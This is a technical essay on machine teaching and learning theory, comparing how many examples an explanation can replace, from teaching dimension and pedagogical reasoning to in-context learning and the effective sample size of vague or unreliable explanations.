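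No-clash teaching may never need more examples than the VC dimension, since nobody knows a class in which it does. A small class due to Manfred Warmuth shows how it differs from recursive teaching. The class has five inputs arranged in a circle and ten rules. Five rules each flag two neighbouring inputs, and the other five each flag two neighbours and the input opposite them. The VC dimension is 2, but any two labelled inputs fit at least two of the rules, so recursive teaching needs three examples to teach even its first rule. No-clash teaching needs only two examples for any rule. If the rule flags two inputs, the teacher shows both. If it flags three, the teacher shows the opposite input and the first of the two neighbours going clockwise.

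Warmuth's class also exposes a gap in a recent attempt at a general proof. In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) remove rules in stages and assume that, at each stage, some set of d labelled inputs fits exactly one remaining rule. In Warmuth's class, where d = 2, no such pair exists at the first stage. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026), Khazaliya and Kuske still called the general question open, but they settled it for one family, in which each rule flags a point and its direct neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are always enough for this family, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete when the class contains only some of a network's neighbourhoods.

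### When teacher and learner reason about each other

People rarely agree on a ranking of rules before a lesson. They can still guess at each other's reasoning. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations, where h is a task and d is a set of examples:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

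The learner applies Bayes' rule, weighting its prior P(h) for each task by how likely the teacher was to choose these examples for that task. The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right task, and α sets how strongly. Each equation depends on the other, so one way to solve them is to start with a learner that ignores how the examples were chosen, work out the best teacher for it, then the best learner for that teacher, and so on.

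Suppose the filter is equally likely to follow a broad rule, "flag if the sender is unknown", or a narrow one, "flag if the sender is unknown and there is a link". α is 1, and the teacher shows one flagged message from a stranger. If the message has no link, the rule must be the broad one. If it has a link, both rules fit, and a face-value learner gives each a probability of 1/2.

A teacher of the broad rule who expects such a learner has two options. A message without a link would leave the learner certain of the right rule, while a message with a link would leave it at 1/2, so the teacher picks the former two times in three. A teacher of the narrow rule can only show a message with a link. A learner that understands this compares a probability of 1 under the narrow rule with 1/3 under the broad one, and gives the narrow rule a probability of 3/4. Further rounds push the figure higher:

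| How the learner thinks the message with a link was picked | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|
| it happened to turn up, and someone labelled it | 1/2 |
| at random from the flagged messages, half of which have links | 2/3 |
| by a teacher who expects a face-value learner | 3/4 |
| by a teacher who expects the learner in the row above | 5/6 |
| by a teacher after endless further rounds | 1 |

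The learner sees the same message in every row. It grows more confident only because a teacher of the broad rule would probably have shown a different one.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths tested the model in three experiments, on concepts with a definite rule, concepts built around a typical member, and causal systems. In the first, learners had to locate a rectangle from marked points. Teachers who could mark two points inside the rectangle tended to put them in opposite corners, and learners who knew that a teacher had placed the points inferred a rectangle that fitted tightly around them. The model's predictions matched people's choices well in all three experiments, so it is a good account of simple lessons in which both sides know the possible concepts, a condition that the experimenters had arranged.

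The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people move through a grid where tiles of some colours were safe and others lost them points. Some participants tried only to score well, while others tried to show an observer which colours were safe. The second group would, for instance, step on safe coloured tiles they did not need to cross. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour learned more from the second group than from the first, even though it did not model the intention to teach. A learner that only copied the moves would have copied the detours too.

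### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

These savings depend on the teacher and learner sharing a convention. The flagged message is enough to teach the three-feature list because the learner prefers the longest list that fits. A learner that prefers the shortest list would conclude from the same message that the filter flags everything. The cautious lesson of four examples gives the right answer under either preference, so a teacher who includes the three near misses doesn't need to know which preference the learner has.

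A learner may also be wrong about whether anyone is teaching. Suppose that, in the two-rule filter, the broad rule is three times as probable as the narrow one. A person who isn't trying to teach picks a flagged message at random, and half of those that the broad rule flags contain links. A literal learner, which assumes a random pick, will then guess the broad rule even after a message with a link, since the odds are still 3 to 2 in its favour. A learner that assumes teaching will guess the narrow rule. They guess correctly this often:

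| | Person picks at random | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Learner assumes a random pick | 75% | 75% |
| Learner assumes teaching | 62.5% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the four combinations fall in this order, with possible ties, if the person and robot share a goal and each strategy is the best reply to the one before it. The literal robot is the best reply to a literal person, the teaching person is the best reply to the literal robot, and the robot that expects teaching is the best reply to the teaching person. The worst combination is therefore a literal person with a robot that expects teaching. Milli and Dragan conclude that a robot should take behaviour literally when it is unsure whether the person is teaching.

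That advice is sound for the worst case, but the best policy on average depends on how often people teach. In the filter example, the learner does better on average by assuming it is being taught if more than one person in three is teaching. Milli and Dragan's results with human data are a stronger reason for caution. The literal robot did better even with people who were trying to teach, which suggests that real teachers depart from the model often enough to mislead a learner that relies on it.

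A teacher can reduce the mismatch by working out what the learner already believes. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) tested whether language models could do this. Simulated students started with different misconceptions about fractions, English word forms or simple functions, and a teacher had to choose examples to correct them. A method that explicitly inferred each student's earlier beliefs did better than GPT-4. With human students, both did better than randomly chosen examples. The comparison shows that explicitly estimating the learner's beliefs can help even a teacher that knows the subject, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models teach.

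### A preference is information too

The message that teaches the three-feature list has exactly the features on the list. A learner that prefers the longest list can get the rule from it almost as directly as from a sentence. The rest of the information comes from that preference, which the learner had before the lesson began. The message itself is no more informative than it was for the cautious learner, which needed three more.

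For the rule "flag if the sender is unknown", a sentence of explanation and a preference among rules each save 1,023 examples. A cautious learner choosing among threshold functions needs all 1,024 messages to learn the rule, but only one if it is told that the filter responds to the presence of a single feature. Ten rules fit that description, and a learner that is told nothing but ranks those ten above all other threshold functions also needs only one message. If the intended rule is not one of the ten, the sentence is false and excludes the right rule, whereas the ranking only places it lower, and the learner can still find it with more examples.

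## How many examples can an explanation replace?

The sentence "the filter responds to the presence of one particular feature" reduces the number of examples needed, even though it doesn't state the rule, because it rules out nearly everything else the learner had thought possible. In general, a true explanation cuts the hypothesis class H down to a smaller class H′ that still contains the intended task.

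Write TD(c, H) for the teaching dimension of task c within the class H. A true explanation can never raise this number. If T is a teaching set for c in H, no other task in H is consistent with T. Every task in H′ is also in H, so no other task in H′ is consistent with T either. The old lesson still works, and a shorter one may now be enough. The saving is the difference:

saving(c) = TD(c, H) − TD(c, H′) ≥ 0

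The same argument applies to a learner that ranks the tasks and picks the highest-ranked one that fits, as long as the ranking stays fixed. It doesn't apply if the explanation is false, because a false explanation can rule out the intended task.

It also doesn't cover an explanation that changes the ranking by giving the learner a new concept. *Conditional Teaching Size* (Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) showed that prior knowledge of this kind can make a task harder to teach, an effect the paper calls interposition. Suppose a learner prefers the rule with the shortest description, and the intended rule is to flag messages with an unknown sender and a link. Three examples teach it. A message with only those two features is marked "flag", and two messages with just one of the features each are marked "pass". Now suppose the learner already has the word "phishing" for messages with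 an unknown sender, a link and no attachment. The rule "flag phishing" fits all three examples and has a shorter description, so the same examples now teach the wrong rule.

### Two features out of ten

Suppose the filter could follow any function of its ten features, so a learner needs all 1,024 possible messages as examples to identify it. Someone then tells the learner that only the sender and the link matter. The filter can flag or pass each of the four combinations of those features, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four examples, one for each combination, identify the right one, so the statement replaces 1,020 examples.

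The statement is cheap. There are 45 ways to pick two features out of ten, so a learner that expects a statement of this form needs only log₂45, or about 5.5 bits, to know which pair it is. (One bit is the answer to one yes/no question.)

Most of the saving comes from the learner knowing the form of the statement in advance, not from those 5.5 bits. Suppose the learner knows that at most two features matter but not which two, which leaves 472 possible rules. The teacher shows the four combinations of sender and link, with the other eight features absent throughout. If the rule depends on both sender and link, changing only the sender changes the label in at least one case, and so does changing only the link. The learner can then conclude that both features matter and, since at most two do, that the others don't. The four examples are enough to identify the rule without anyone naming the pair.

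Even "flag nothing" takes only six examples. The teacher shows one message with no features and five more in which each feature appears in a different set of three. This works for up to ten features, because there are ten ways to choose three messages out of five. Any two features then appear together in at least one message, each appears without the other in at least one, and both are absent from the first message. Every rule that flags anything would therefore wrongly flag at least one of the six.

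The table uses the rule "flag if the sender is unknown and there is a link". The column for random examples gives a number that is enough for 95 percent confidence, assuming that each feature is present half the time, independently of the others.

| The learner knows that... | Rules left | Chosen examples | Random examples | Bits in the chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 | 10,161 | 1,024 |
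| at most two features matter | 472 | 4 | 32 | 44 |
| only the sender and the link matter | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Naming the pair makes the chosen examples shorter to send, though it doesn't reduce their number. The learner would otherwise need each ten-bit message along with its one-bit label. Once it knows the pair, it can go through the four combinations in a fixed order and needs only the labels. Naming the pair therefore takes 5.5 bits and saves 40. It also halves the number of random examples needed.

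### One bit for a million examples

A one-bit explanation saves the most examples in a class where one rule flags nothing and each of the others flags a single input. With n inputs, a cautious learner needs n examples to be sure that the rule flags nothing. Suppose the teacher first says whether the rule flags anything. If it doesn't, only one rule is left and the learner needs no examples. If it does, the flagged input identifies the rule, so the worst case falls from n examples to 1.

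But "flag nothing" was the only rule that needed many examples. If all n + 1 rules are equally likely, a lesson takes an average of 2n/(n + 1) examples without the answer and n/(n + 1) with it. The answer therefore saves about one example per lesson, whether there are ten inputs or a million.

The saving also depends on the learner. A learner that expects the teacher to be brief needs at most one example for any rule in this class even without the answer, so the answer doesn't improve its worst case. An explanation saves the most examples when it gives the learner information the learner could not have worked out alone.

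### Rules that rarely disagree

Now suppose that only two rules are left, and they disagree on a fraction ε of the inputs that arrive. The chance that m random examples contain no disagreement is (1 − ε)ᵐ. To push it below 5 percent, the learner needs roughly 3/ε examples:

| Share of inputs on which the rules disagree | Random examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
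| 0 | no number is enough |

The sender and link rules disagree on 1 percent of last month's mail, so the sentence "go by the sender, not the link" can replace 299 random messages. If every message from a stranger had contained a link and no message from an acquaintance had, the two rules would have agreed on all the mail, and no amount of it could have replaced the sentence. Similarly, no number of the CoinRun agent's training levels could have shown it which rule was intended.

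One chosen counterexample, a flagged message from a stranger with no link, does as much as the sentence here. So an explanation can be worth hundreds of random examples, or infinitely many, and still be worth only one chosen example. (A neural network, which adjusts gradually and doesn't discard rules outright, may need more than one; the CoinRun agent needed about 2,000 altered levels.)

The sentence "flag if the sender is unknown" states the full rule, so it excludes every rival rule, including those the teacher never thought of. To choose the counterexample or mention the link, however, the teacher must have thought of the link rule.

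### Why sentences and examples are poor units

Sentences and examples both vary in how much information they carry, so these results don't support a general rule such as "one sentence is worth 1,020 examples". A long enough sentence could list the filter's output for all 1,024 messages, and the choice of an example's input can itself carry information.

When inputs arrive at random, the teacher contributes only the labels. Each label is one bit, so m labels can distinguish at most 2ᵐ rules. A teacher who picks the inputs can convey much more. For instance, one message can teach any of the 1,024 list rules to a learner that prefers the longest list that fits. The label is always "flag", so all ten bits come from the choice of message. A sentence that lists the required features also takes ten bits, one for whether each feature is required.

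A teacher who knows the rule can convey more than one bit with a single label, even to a cautious learner. Suppose a filter flags messages that contain one particular feature out of ten possible ones. If the teacher shows a flagged message with only that feature, the learner can eliminate the other nine rules. A learner that chooses which messages to ask about may need four labels, because three yes/no answers can distinguish at most eight rules. The teacher needs only one because it already knows which message will get the surprising answer.

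Comparing explanations with examples therefore requires a common unit, and the natural one is the number of bits it takes to send each.

### When the examples are shorter than the rule

Examples can sometimes specify a concept in fewer bits than an explanation. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018) give an everyday case in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*. Most people will understand that the concept is currencies that are legal tender today if they hear that dollars, euros and yen are examples but Deutschmarks are not. The four names are about as short as the description.

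Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, turned this into a measurement. They define the teaching size of a task as the number of bits in the smallest set of examples from which a given learner picks the right task:

TS(c) = min { bits in S : the learner picks c when it sees S }

The number of examples can be misleading, because a single example may be very long. One small program in the experiment has a lesson with one example, which turns 0000 into 10001 and takes nine symbols. The same program also has a lesson with two examples that take only four symbols in total: an empty input gives 01, and 1 gives 1.

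The tasks in the experiment were programs in P3, a language with seven instructions that can in principle compute anything a computer can. The learner tried programs from the shortest upwards and picked the first that gave the right output on every example within a time limit. The teacher went through sets of examples from the smallest upwards and noted which program the learner picked for each. Telle and colleagues found that the examples were almost always shorter, in bits, than the program they taught.

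One program outputs 111 when its input is empty and nothing when its input is 1. It has seven instructions, which take 7 × log₂7 ≈ 19.7 bits, while those two examples take 14 bits in the code that Telle and colleagues used. Very simple programs are shorter than their examples. Copying the input takes four instructions, or 11.2 bits, while the example used to teach it, 010 → 010, takes 16. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a second method of teaching and again found that the examples were usually shorter than the programs.

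The design favoured this result because Telle and colleagues stopped at lessons of 15 bits, which excluded any program that needed a longer lesson, however short the program was. Some of the useful programs they list look less favourable. For example, the program that shifts a string one place to the left takes 11 instructions, or about 31 bits, and the two examples they give for it take 38 bits.

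Programs in this language are also longer than they need to be. In the replication by Ferri and colleagues, the original method taught 2,032 programs, and the search covered roughly the first 1.9 billion. It takes 11 bits to number 2,032 programs and 31 to number 1.9 billion. A program written out in full needs extra bits to distinguish it from all the useless ones, whereas with examples the learner searches through them.

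Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo proved that the shortest program for a task is never longer than the task's teaching size plus a constant, which limits how much shorter than the program the examples can be. This holds because a program can contain the examples and a copy of the learner's search procedure, use them to find the task, and then carry it out. The constant is roughly the length of the search procedure, so whatever the examples leave out must already be in the learner. Telle and colleagues similarly conclude that examples can be the shorter message when the learner has a powerful way of searching and a prior that suits the tasks.

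An explanation in words also depends on what the learner already knows. "Only the sender and the link matter" takes 5.5 bits only if the learner knows the ten features and expects a statement about two of them.

### Explanations that come with corrections

The explanations so far come once, before the examples, but a teacher can also explain individual cases. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that classifies animals one at a time and justifies each answer by comparing the animal to one it has already seen. For example, the learner might call a seahorse a mammal because a seahorse resembles a horse. The teacher then gives the right label, "fish", and a feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water".

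The analysis assumes that the inputs fall into m groups, which the learner doesn't know, and that all inputs in a group have the same label. For any two groups with different labels, every input in one has some feature that no input in the other has, and the teacher always names such a feature. "Lives in water" separates the seahorse's group from the horse's, though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals. Any task that a decision tree with m leaves can express meets these conditions.

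Under these assumptions, the learner makes at most m² mistakes, even if the number of available features is infinite. The algorithm keeps at most one representative of each group, with a list of conditions that an input must meet to count as similar. Each mistake either adds a new representative with one condition or adds a condition to an existing representative's list. Each added condition permanently excludes at least one more group, so no list grows beyond m conditions. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, and Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the algorithm can make at least 36 in the worst case. In one run on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features and seven labels, it made 14 mistakes before learning the classification.

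Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, removed the assumption about groups and found the most that such explanations can save. Suppose the filter responds to one of infinitely many features. The learner answers "pass" every time, citing a message with no features, until it makes a mistake. The teacher then has to name a feature that distinguishes that message from the cited one. In this class, the teacher names the feature that the filter responds to, so the learner never makes another mistake.

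A learner given only labels can be forced to make any number of mistakes. An adversary can always present a message that has infinitely many of the remaining candidate features and lacks infinitely many others. Whichever answer the learner gives, the adversary can declare it wrong and still leave infinitely many candidates.

The gap can grow without limit, but it grows very slowly as features are added. With n features and labels only, the best learner makes at most log₂n mistakes, rounded down, because it can choose the label that fits most of the remaining candidates and so eliminate at least half of them with each mistake. That is at most three mistakes for ten features and 19 for a million, compared with one when the teacher gives explanations. One explanation is enough here because the feature the teacher names is the whole rule.

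At the other extreme, Bar Oz and colleagues show how to turn any problem with labels into one with explanations that don't help the learner. The teacher's feature is "is this particular input", which is true of the new case and false of the old one, as the protocol requires, but gives no information about any other input. All these limits assume a teacher who never errs. For some classes, each wrong correction can lead the learner to make about as many additional mistakes as it would make on the whole task with a faultless teacher.

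### Constraints on how a model responds

Some explanations describe how a model's output should depend on its input, for example that the background of a photograph should make no difference. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) expresses them as constraints on the model's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. A person or another model supplies the constraint for k sample inputs, and the learner considers only models that satisfy it on those inputs to within a tolerance τ.

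The theory treats this as a cut in the hypothesis class. With n labelled examples, the standard guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error exceeds that of the best model in H by at most

2Rₙ(H) + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here Rₙ(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the models in H can fit random labels. The explanation replaces H with the models that roughly satisfy the constraint, and it changes the 2 inside the logarithm to a 4. The comparison is now with the best model that satisfies the constraint, and a constraint that is too tight can exclude every good model.

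Pukdee and colleagues calculated the gain for linear models whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. If the weights have length at most B, the usual limit on Rₙ(H) is B/√n. Suppose an explanation gives the direction of the right weights to within 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees). With 1,000 features, their formula multiplies the limit by about 0.1, so this term reaches the same size with a hundredth of the examples. With ten features, the same explanation rules out a smaller share of the possible directions, so the formula multiplies the limit by 0.4 and the term needs about a sixth of the examples.

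The other term in the guarantee doesn't shrink, so the overall saving is smaller. With 1,000 features and 95 percent confidence, the learner needs about 2.2 times fewer examples for the same overall guarantee when B = 1, and about 21 times fewer when B = 10. Both figures assume that the best model satisfies the constraint and that k is large enough for the learner to know the constraint precisely. For a network with one layer of m hidden units, the guarantee improves only if τ is below 2B/(3m), so a larger network needs a more precise explanation.

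Pukdee and colleagues also used crude explanations, taken from simple rules such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a favourable restaurant review. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews for most amounts of labelled data. The constraints helped mainly when there were few labels.

### Worked steps

A teacher can also show how to get from each input to its output. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) analyses learners that see a chain of thought, the written steps of the reasoning, with every training example but are tested only on their final answers. In one of its examples, the task is to decide whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger. A learner that reads the numbers like software versions, with 10 above 9, gets most pairs of decimals right. The steps "write 8.9 as 8.90, then compare digit by digit" contradict that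 reading even on a pair where both methods give the same answer.

The analysis extends the calculation for rules that rarely disagree. For two procedures h₁ and h₂, Altabaa and colleagues define the information in the steps as

I(h₁, h₂) = −ln P(h₁ and h₂ give the same steps and the same answer)

where P is the probability over random inputs. A rival then fits m worked examples with probability e^(−mI). Let I(ε) be the smallest value of I for any rival whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For a finite class, it follows that

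m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

worked examples are enough to exclude every such rival with probability at least 1 − δ. Without the steps, I(ε) can be as small as −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε, and the formula gives the usual number of examples, proportional to 1/ε. Altabaa and colleagues extend the result to infinite classes and prove lower limits in terms of the same quantity, so the gain isn't just a product of a generous bound.

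The result assumes that the training and test inputs come from the same source, and that each procedure in the class determines its steps as well as its answers. The steps must also be the ones the intended procedure would produce.

The two filter rules show how many examples an explanation can replace. Suppose a clerk labels last month's mail and writes next to each message either "checked the sender" or "checked for a link", depending on the rule in use. The two rules give different notes on every message, so one example with a note replaces the 299 with only labels. If the clerk adds the note to only half of the messages, five random examples are enough. If the clerk writes only "checked the message", the note is the same under both rules, and the learner needs all 299 examples again.

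## What is an explanation worth if it is vague, partial or possibly wrong?

The explanations so far were true, and it was clear which tasks they excluded. Everyday explanations are often less precise or less reliable. A colleague might say "I think the filter goes by the sender", or a manual might cover only half the cases or describe last year's filter. If we use an explanation to remove tasks from the hypothesis class, a false one can permanently rule out the intended task. It is safer to let the explanation change how probable each task is.

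Suppose the filter responds to one of ten features, each equally probable. The colleague is talking about the right filter nine times in ten, and otherwise about an unrelated one that could follow any of the ten rules. On hearing "the sender", the learner should give the sender rule a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. Examples then enter through Bayes' rule:

P(task | explanation, examples) ∝ P(task | explanation) × P(examples | task)

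If the filter now flags a message whose only feature is a link, that one example overturns the explanation. The sender rule drops to zero and the link rule rises from 0.01 to 1.

### In-context learning as inference

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. According to an influential theory, the model is in effect doing the calculation above. Its training text came from many tasks, so inferring which task produced the words so far helps it predict the next word. Under this theory, the prior reflects how common each task was in training, and the examples in the prompt reweight it.

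Xie and colleagues (2022) proved that this works for an artificial language, though only in the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that a finite number is enough, and that this number grows only polynomially as the required accuracy and confidence rise. Their proof assumes that tasks are distinguishable and not too rare in training, and that successive examples are nearly independent. They conclude that the examples mostly help identify a task the model already learned in training.

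A few examples can also point to the wrong task. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) analyses a learner whose training tasks come in clusters. Its error can rise with the first few examples, because they favour the wrong cluster, and then fall as more arrive. The analysis also explains why examples with random labels often help. A few can be enough to locate the right cluster, but with more of them the model starts to fit the bad labels and gets worse. Lin and Lee saw this reversal in several language models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

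*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measures loss in units of information and shows that no predictor beats the Bayesian one on average. The Bayesian predictor's total loss from not knowing the task, over all the examples, equals the information those examples carry about the task, so it can't exceed the predictor's initial uncertainty about the task. With 1,024 equally probable rules, the limit is 10 bits. An explanation that rules out all but two of them lowers the limit to 1 bit.

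### Specificity, reliability and effective sample size

In most of this work the prior comes only from training, but an explanation in the prompt can also supply one. *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Huang and Ge, 2025) studies a narrow case in which the prompt gives the average of the inputs. It proves that a simplified Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to use that average. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) gives a general account that treats any explanation as a prior with two properties.

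*Specificity* is how little uncertainty the explanation leaves about the task, assuming it is about the right task. *Reliability* is the probability that it is about the right task. For example, directions that get you within a street or so of the right house are reliable but not very specific, while exact directions to the wrong house are specific but irrelevant.

To put numbers on both, Nguyen and colleagues use linear regression. A task is a list of d weights, and each output is a weighted sum of d random inputs plus noise:

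y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + noise

The inputs and the noise all have variance 1. With no explanation, each weight varies around 0 with variance τ₀², which is 10 in the worked figures below. An explanation supplies a guess mᵢ for each weight. If it is relevant, the true weight varies around the guess with variance τ², and the specificity is the precision c = 1/τ². Guesses that are typically within 0.1 of the truth have c = 100. If the explanation is irrelevant, the guesses have nothing to do with the task. With reliability p, the learner's prior is therefore a mixture:

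p × (normal around m, variance τ²) + (1 − p) × (normal around 0, variance τ₀²)

The learner's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and the output without noise. The *effective sample size*, or ESS, converts an explanation's effect on this error into examples. Take a learner with the explanation and n examples, and find the number of examples n* that brings it to the same error without the explanation. Then

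ESSₙ = n* − n

If ten examples plus the explanation do as well as 25 examples alone, the explanation is worth 15 examples. All the theoretical figures below are for the Bayesian learner, which makes the best possible use of the information it has.

### Why 100 becomes 106

If the explanation is reliable (p = 1) and the learner otherwise knows almost nothing about the weights, the explanation alone leaves an error of τ² = 1/c in each weight, or d/c in total across d weights. For five weights and c = 100, the total error is 0.05.

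Now take t examples and no explanation. On average, each example adds one unit of precision about every weight. If the precision always came out even, t examples would leave an error of d/t, and the explanation would be worth exactly c examples. But random inputs are more informative about some combinations of weights than others, and unevenness is costly. If a weight has precision 50 half the time and 150 the other half, its average error is 1/75, although its average precision is 100. The exact calculation gives an error of d/(t − d − 1). Setting the two errors equal gives

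d/c = d/(t − d − 1), so t = c + d + 1

For d = 5 and c = 100, the explanation is worth 106 examples. A teacher who chose inputs to spread the precision evenly would need only 100 examples to match it.

After many examples, the d + 1 disappears because uneven inputs affect both learners almost equally. Precisions add, so a learner with the explanation and n examples has a precision of about c + n for each weight. Without the explanation it has c₀ + n, where c₀ = 1/τ₀² is the precision of its original prior, here 0.1. It therefore needs c − c₀, or 99.9, extra examples to catch up. The explanation is still worth 103 examples at n = 100, and 101 at n = 400.

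Although these figures are steady, the explanation improves accuracy far less as examples accumulate. Before any examples, it cuts the error from 50 to 0.05. After 100 examples, it cuts it only from about 0.053 to about 0.025, so those last 103 examples would hardly have been worth collecting.

A vague explanation is worth far less. At c = 1, where the guesses are typically off by 1, it replaces 5.9 examples. An explanation that removes a share s of the initial variance in d weights is always worth at least s × d examples. Halving the variance in five weights is therefore worth at least 2.5 examples, and the computed value is 2.7.

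### Explanations that cover part of the task

Suppose a reliable explanation gives precise guesses for some of the five weights and leaves the rest open. Nguyen and colleagues worked out its value at c = 100:

| Weights covered | ESS with no examples | After 10 examples | After 100 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 35.2 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 44.0 | 55.1 |
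| 4 | 4.6 | 26.4 | 68.5 | 77.0 |
| 5 | 106 | 105 | 103 | 101 |

With no examples, an explanation that covers four of the five weights is worth 4.6 examples, and covering the fifth adds about 100 more. Each weight it leaves out adds 10 to the error, while each covered weight adds only 0.01. An explanation that covers three weights therefore leaves an error of about 20. Three examples without the explanation also leave two directions completely unknown and an error of about 20, so the explanation is worth about three examples, however precisely it specifies those three weights.

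As examples determine the weights that the explanation leaves out, its precision on the k weights it covers begins to matter, and the ESS rises towards k(c − c₀)/d. For three weights the limit is 59.9. The ESS rises only if the guesses are precise enough that c − c₀ is greater than d. At c = 1, the ESS of an explanation of three weights falls from 2.9 to 0.6 after 100 examples, because the examples soon make the explanation redundant.

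So precise advice about part of a task and a batch of examples can be more useful together than separately. Someone who tries to do a whole job from a manual that perfectly covers four-fifths of it may find the manual almost useless, but it may help them a lot if they have also watched the job for a week.

### Explanations that may be about something else

Now suppose the explanation covers all five weights perfectly but has a one-in-ten chance of being about a different task. With no examples to check it against, the best the learner can do is hedge, by multiplying each guess by 0.9. If the explanation is relevant, each weight is then off by a tenth of its value, for an average squared error of 0.1. If it is irrelevant, the error is 10 from the unknown weight plus 8.1 from the misleading guess. The average is

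0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 18.1 = 1.9

per weight, or 9.5 for all five. In general, the error cannot fall below (1 − p²)τ₀²d. Examples alone reach 9.5 when there are about 4.7 of them, so that is the most the explanation can be worth in advance.

| Specificity c | Typical error of each guess | ESS if p = 1 | ESS if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
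| 10 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 105.9 | 4.7 |

Raising an explanation's specificity from 10 to 100 is worth 90 examples if the explanation is certain to apply, but almost nothing if there is a 10 percent chance that it doesn't. When the learner knows very little beforehand, a doubtful explanation is worth at most p²d examples, where p is the probability that it applies and d is the number of weights in the task. With 50 weights and the same 10 percent doubt, that limit is about 41 examples, compared with 151 for a reliable explanation. Most of the loss comes from the cases in which the explanation is useless, and only a little from not knowing which cases those are. Telling the learner each time whether the explanation applies would raise the limit only to pd, which for five weights is an increase from 4.05 to 4.5 examples.

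Examples raise the ceiling on the explanation's value, because they are evidence about whether it applies. If the outputs are close to what the guesses predict, the learner raises its trust above 90 percent, and if they are far off, it lowers that trust. The value of the c = 100 explanation hardly changes over the first few examples and is 4.6 after three. With fewer than five examples, the learner still does badly whenever the explanation is irrelevant, because it has nothing else to determine the weights. The value then rises quickly, to 6.7 after five examples, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after 100. Its limit is about 90, nine-tenths of the value of a reliable explanation.

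The value of a vague explanation never recovers in this way. With no examples, a vague but reliable explanation with c ≈ 0.52 is also worth about 4.7 examples, so its user would have no reason to prefer it to the precise but doubtful one. After 100 examples, the vague one is worth 0.45 examples and the doubtful one 83.5. Someone writing instructions for a learner that will also see examples should therefore be precise, even at some risk of being wrong, provided the learner knows about the risk.

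### Networks that learn how far to trust explanations

To test whether real learners get this much out of an explanation, Nguyen and colleagues trained small Transformers, with 9.5 million parameters, on the five-weight problem. The networks were of the same kind as those in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which were trained to predict outputs from prompts full of examples of a linear function. Half of Nguyen and colleagues' prompts included the guesses. No prompt gave the specificity or the reliability, so each network had to learn both from experience, over about 41 million prompts.

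The networks came close to the Bayesian learner when the test prompts resembled the training ones. The largest gap with no examples was at c = 10 and p = 1, where the explanation was worth 14.3 examples to the networks and 16.1 to the Bayesian learner. In every other case, the two values were within 0.3 of each other. Even at c = 10 and p = 1, the networks removed 98.6 percent of the initial error, compared with 99.0 percent for the Bayesian learner.

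When the reliability of explanations changed between training and testing, the networks kept using explanations as they had learned to in training. Those trained with one irrelevant explanation in ten multiplied the guesses by about 0.88, even when every test explanation was relevant, and so got only 60 percent of the available value. Networks trained only on relevant explanations made the opposite mistake. With no examples, they still did nearly as well as possible at p = 0.9. But from six examples onwards, the explanation made their predictions worse than having no explanation, because they kept relying on it when the examples contradicted it. Networks trained with one irrelevant explanation in a hundred avoided this problem. They relied on explanations almost as much at the start, but had seen enough bad ones to learn to check them against the examples.

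### Language models and stated uncertainty

For pretrained language models, Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler task. The prompt lists a few numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next one. The model's answer should be as close as possible to the distribution's mean. An explanation adds one sentence about this mean, for example that it came from another normal distribution, centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30. That is as precise as (60/30)² = 4 examples, so c = 4. If the numbers are 548 and 431, the best answer counts the stated mean four times and each number once:

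(4 × 510 + 548 + 431) / 6 ≈ 503

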